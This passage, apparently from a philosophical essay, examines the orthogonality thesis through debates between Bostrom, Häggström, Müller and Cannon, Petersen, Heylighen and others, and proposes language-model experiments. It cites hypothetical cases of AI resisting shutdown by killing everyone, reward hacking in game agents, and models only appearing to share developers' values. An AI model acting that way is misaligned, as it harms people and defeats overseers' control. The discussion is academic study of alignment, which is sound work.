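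These possibilities support the claim that such agents could exist. They are less useful for predicting what training will produce, because a motive that a strong enough desire could override might still outweigh competing desires in most of the systems people build.

### What follows for biases

By Bostrom's definition, an agent is less intelligent to the extent that it predicts or plans badly. A bias that causes such errors can therefore shrink as the agent becomes more intelligent, without any change in its goals. Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips and has $9,000 to spend on wire. A high list price raises its estimate of what wire is worth, so it pays $900 a tonne when it could have paid $600, and gets 10 tonnes instead of 15. Without this anchoring bias, it could make 50 percent more paperclips, and making them would still be its only goal.

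The result is different if what psychologists call a bias is part of the agent's goal. With better reasoning, the agent that cares three times as much about a child it can identify would become better at saving identified children. Nothing in the thesis suggests it would stop giving them extra weight.

The thesis doesn't imply that goals never change. Armstrong says explicitly that he is discussing which agents can exist, not how an agent's goals would change as it became more intelligent. The expectation that agents will preserve their goals comes from Omohundro's separate argument. The thesis also doesn't imply that biases always shrink. Intelligence is overall skill, so an agent can become much more intelligent and still keep a bias that rarely hurts its performance.

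Inconsistent choices fit the derivation less neatly than epistemic errors do. Better reasoning can correct a mistaken estimate of a price without changing the agent's goal. But an agent with circular preferences has no stable ranking to preserve, so it has to give up at least one of those preferences to become consistent. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect it to give up any particular one.

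### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but object to its use in the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with a claim that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control. They think the claim about control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. People can step back from a game of chess, let a child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up. A system that far exceeded people in every respect should also be able to reflect on its goals. If the system has only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how it would start thinking about anything beyond the game.

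Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. They ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the program could have some of these thoughts but not others.

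Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a program can consider a statement without concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to conclude that it isn't. It could also consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the claim is false, and a clever program would reject it. The program needs a standard to decide whether to swap its goal for another, and until it makes the swap, its only standard is its present goal.

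Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular. He assumes that stable final goals are possible and that "better" has a meaning only relative to them, which is what his opponents dispute. Müller and Cannon can also point out that people do revise their goals. Häggström's explanation is that people don't know clearly what their final goals are. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. Dung's other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from people in this respect, is easier to defend, but it leaves open which systems would differ.

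The exchange shows why reflection might correct an error but leave a goal unchanged. An agent can check its estimate of the price of wire against what sellers charge, but it may find nothing outside a final goal to check that goal against.

### Knowing what people meant

People might also give a system a badly worded goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells Yudkowsky's story about a system whose developers want it to make people happy. It measures happiness by counting smiles, and it fills the universe with microscopic smiling faces. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to such stories, arguing that a superintelligent system would know that its designers had meant something else and that nearly everyone would find the plan absurd. If it went ahead anyway, it would be ignoring overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. Such a system would presumably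 make similar mistakes on other subjects, and would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore that a system could understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it. Understanding people would help the system predict them, but whether it acted on their intentions would depend on the goals its builders had given it. The builders would have to make following those intentions one of its goals, possibly before the system could understand them.

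Much of the dispute depends on the system's goal. If the system aims to do what its designers meant, and counting smiles is only its current guess about what that was, then Loosemore is right. Its plan rests on an epistemic error, which better reasoning should correct. If the number of smiles is instead its final goal, Bensinger is right. The designers made a mistake when they built the system, but it is making none by its own standards, much like the agent that ran past the coin. It hasn't ignored any evidence about how to produce more smiles, so there is no reason to expect it to make mistakes elsewhere.

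Language models are not superintelligent, but they can usually explain what someone meant by a clumsy request, so developers no longer have to define happiness in code before a system can understand the word. Developers still have to make the system act on that understanding, and its ability to explain their intentions well is not evidence that it acts on them.

### Whether a great reasoner would discover what is right

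If there are moral facts, an agent might be able to check its goals against them. Häggström lists three conditions for this to change the goals of any sufficiently intelligent agent: objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), the agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must move the agent to act on them (moral internalism). *Against Coercion* (2026) offers a guarded hope that, if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values even if its designers wanted otherwise. The hope is guarded because nobody has settled what those values are or how an AI would discover them.

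Many metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, favour each of these views. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share lower.

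Dung also argues that the combination would not make a superintelligent system moral. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well but aren't motivated by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but never feels any need to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist but deny that he makes genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would come with a motive. They would have to describe a superintelligent system that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone in the same way, so internalism would not rule out such a system. Moreover, many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI system might be neither.

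A moral realist could reply that a system incapable of genuine moral judgement lacks some knowledge, and so isn't fully intelligent. Bostrom's definition allows for such a system, because an agent could be superb at instrumental reasoning and still lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. The realist is then using a wider sense of intelligence, as Müller and Cannon do, and the disagreement about which minds are possible is partly about what "intelligence" means. What kind of system training would produce is still a substantive question. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, moral sensitivity would tend to come with general intelligence, even though a system could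 in principle have one without the other.

If the moral realists are right, more human-like biases would be errors. A good enough reasoner might discover that Sidgwick was right to reject discounting the future, and stop doing it. It might also stop giving extra weight to identified victims. But an agent that followed the moral truth would not necessarily be good for people. Häggström recounts a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which pleasure turns out to be the only thing that matters. The agent would then have strong moral reasons to turn all matter, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

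Häggström credits Armstrong with an idea that falls between every agent's goals reaching the same end point and there being no end point at all. Goals might settle at one of a limited number of end points, depending on where they started. Designers could then influence which end point a system reached, but could not give it any goal they liked and expect the goal to last.

### Goals that an agent has to work out

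Petersen argues that intelligence could push an agent towards ethics even if there are no moral facts to discover. He starts by pointing out that most goals are vague. An agent told to maximise paperclips, for example, needs to know whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count. Nobody could write down all the answers in advance, so the agent has to learn what its goal is.

If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, that reason looks like its real final goal, but if it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution to this puzzle is that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for the version that fits best with its other goals, beliefs and plans. This standard, coherence, is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

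Coherence also applies over time. An agent with a settled plan must be able to rely on its future selves, which Hortense cannot do. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant that carries on its work. Petersen adds that the connection also extends back to the agent's designers. They wanted clips that hold paper together, so a coherent agent would make useful clips and leave some people alive to use them. The designers' goals are also connected to those of other people. Petersen thinks an agent that looked for a coherent combination of everyone's goals would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

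The step backwards seems the weakest. An agent has reason to want its successors to share its goal, since they will carry it out, but it has no similar reason to share its predecessors' goals. It could use the designers' purposes as evidence of what "paperclip" meant and ignore everything else they cared about. Coherence alone doesn't rule out horrible goals either, as Petersen acknowledges with Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

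Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough that the agent doesn't need to learn them, such as producing a piece of alloy of an exactly specified shape. He gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical. An argument with six independent steps, each with an 82 percent chance of being right, would have about the same chance of being right at every step (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30).

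His early steps are more convincing than his later ones. Reasoning can make a vague goal more specific, which can change what an agent pursues without correcting any belief about the world. The agent that cares about identified victims would make its goal more specific by working out who counts as identified.

### Where beliefs and values run together

All of this assumes that an agent's beliefs and values are separate things, and some critics of the thesis doubt that. In expected utility theory, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

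Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*),

where the sum runs over possible states of the world *w*, *P*(*w*) is the probability of each, and *U*(*a*, *w*) is the utility of taking the action in that state. Suppose we double the probabilities of some states, rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1, and halve the utilities in the states we doubled. Every action's total changes by the same proportion, so the agent makes the same choices as before. The choice to pay for the named child's operation is ambiguous in the same way, since either an inflated estimate or an extra weight could produce it.

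Evidence such as the hospital records can often separate beliefs from values, but beliefs that no evidence could test may never separate cleanly from values.

Learning can also change the concepts an agent uses to state its goals. Suppose an agent wants to keep a certain person alive and then learns how to make an exact copy of that person. It has to decide whether the copy counts as that person. Neither the facts about copying nor the original goal settles this, and a more intelligent agent would run into more cases like it. It might also notice that it had been treating similar cases differently for no reason, and revise its values to treat them alike. On this view, goals tend to shift as intelligence grows, but different agents need not end up with the same goals.

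This objection works better against Yudkowsky's strong form than against Bostrom's thesis. If some goals are awkward to restate in the concepts of a more intelligent agent, combining them with high intelligence takes extra work, but it is not necessarily impossible. The objection also makes it harder to predict that biases will shrink while goals stay fixed, because some changes made on reflection will not be clearly either corrections or changes of values.

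### Models that learn knowledge and values from the same text

Heylighen argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. People who condemn murder and recommend helping others wrote most of the training text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns what people approve of. If someone asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model may suggest new materials and machines. Heylighen says it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

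He also thinks that intelligence could not work without built-in values. A chess player choosing among about 30 moves at each of 60 turns would face 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Real situations offer far more options than chess, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything and use its values to decide what is relevant. A system that judged every step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would have too many possibilities to consider.

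The calculation shows that no agent can examine every option, but it doesn't show that an agent needs many values or human values. Chess programs play better than any person without examining all 10⁸⁸ sequences, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen replies to such examples that shortcuts for one kind of problem don't work for others, which may be true. But a system could learn from human text which steps usually work, and use that knowledge for a goal the writers would have hated.

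Heylighen's account of training is also incomplete. Human writing includes propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers, so a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too. Developers then train models further with rewards, which Heylighen treats as strengthening the tendency to give good answers. But rewards can strengthen other tendencies too. When Howe and Carroll trained versions of one small model towards opposite preferences, each version learned to argue for its own. Heylighen himself warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones. His account is probably more accurate about what today's training tends to produce than about what is possible.

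### Inferring morality from intelligence

More capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, according to research that Myers and Everett (2026) cite in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, including learning from human feedback, and say that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. On this explanation, intelligence and good behaviour rise together because the same companies work on both.

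Myers and Everett studied whether people see a more intelligent AI system as having better moral understanding and stronger moral motives. Earlier research gave reasons to expect either answer. Stellar and Willer found in 2018 that people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, though they said moral character should not matter to how well someone does a job. This suggests that people connect ability with goodness. But Koverola and colleagues found in 2022 that people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when it came from brain-enhancing technology. People might judge AI systems similarly, since their intelligence is also artificial.

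Myers and Everett worry that someone who trusts AI models because they are intelligent may be right for the wrong reason. Suppose 90 of 100 capable models have had careful safety training. A person who trusts every capable model will usually be right. If competition then leads companies to cut back and only 40 of the 100 have had the training, the same person will usually be wrong, and won't be able to tell from the models' intelligence that anything has changed. Treating intelligence itself as the evidence would then have been a mistake from the start, though it caused little trouble while most models were carefully trained.

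### What language models could show

Experiments on language models could test some versions of the thesis much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist | A capable system with a strange goal |
| People could build them | Attempts to train equally capable models towards different goals |
| No goal is harder than another to combine with intelligence | Extra training needed, or ability lost, for some goals |
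| Greater ability does not by itself improve goals | Models of different ability with the same training in values |
| More thinking leaves goals as they were | One model with different amounts of thinking |

No number of well-behaved models could refute the claim about possible minds, because the next model might behave differently. Howe and Carroll's experiment modestly supports the claim about building, as does Buchanan and Foster's success in setting a model's risk aversion close to a chosen level. Both studies used small models and narrow preferences, which are very different from the final goals of a superintelligent agent.

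Dung finds further support in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems from an equally wide variety of rewards. A system would learn almost nothing from a reward that came only once in a billion attempts. If broad ability requires certain kinds of reward, intelligence would limit goals indirectly. That limit might be weak, though, because a system's goal can differ from what its developers rewarded, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin.

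The correlation between capability and moral agreement is weak evidence about whether ability improves goals, because safety training varies along with ability. A better experiment would be to give models of several sizes the same training in values and then test whether the larger ones behave better in situations the training did not cover. Even if they did, the larger models might care more about what is right, or they might only be better at working out what their developers wanted to see.

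Existing results don't settle whether more thinking changes goals. Small models' risk aversion shifted when Buchanan and Foster had them write out their reasoning, but those models probably had no settled preference to begin with. An experiment could state a goal in the prompt, such as saving as many children as possible, and add an irrelevant number that tends to distort the model's estimates. If thinking only corrects errors, the distortion should shrink as the model thinks for longer, and the model should keep pursuing the stated goal. Leaving the goal out of half the prompts would show whether longer thinking also changes the goal the model adopts when the prompt doesn't state one. Neither half would show which goals, if any, the model pursues for their own sake, because a goal adopted for one task may be a means to something else.
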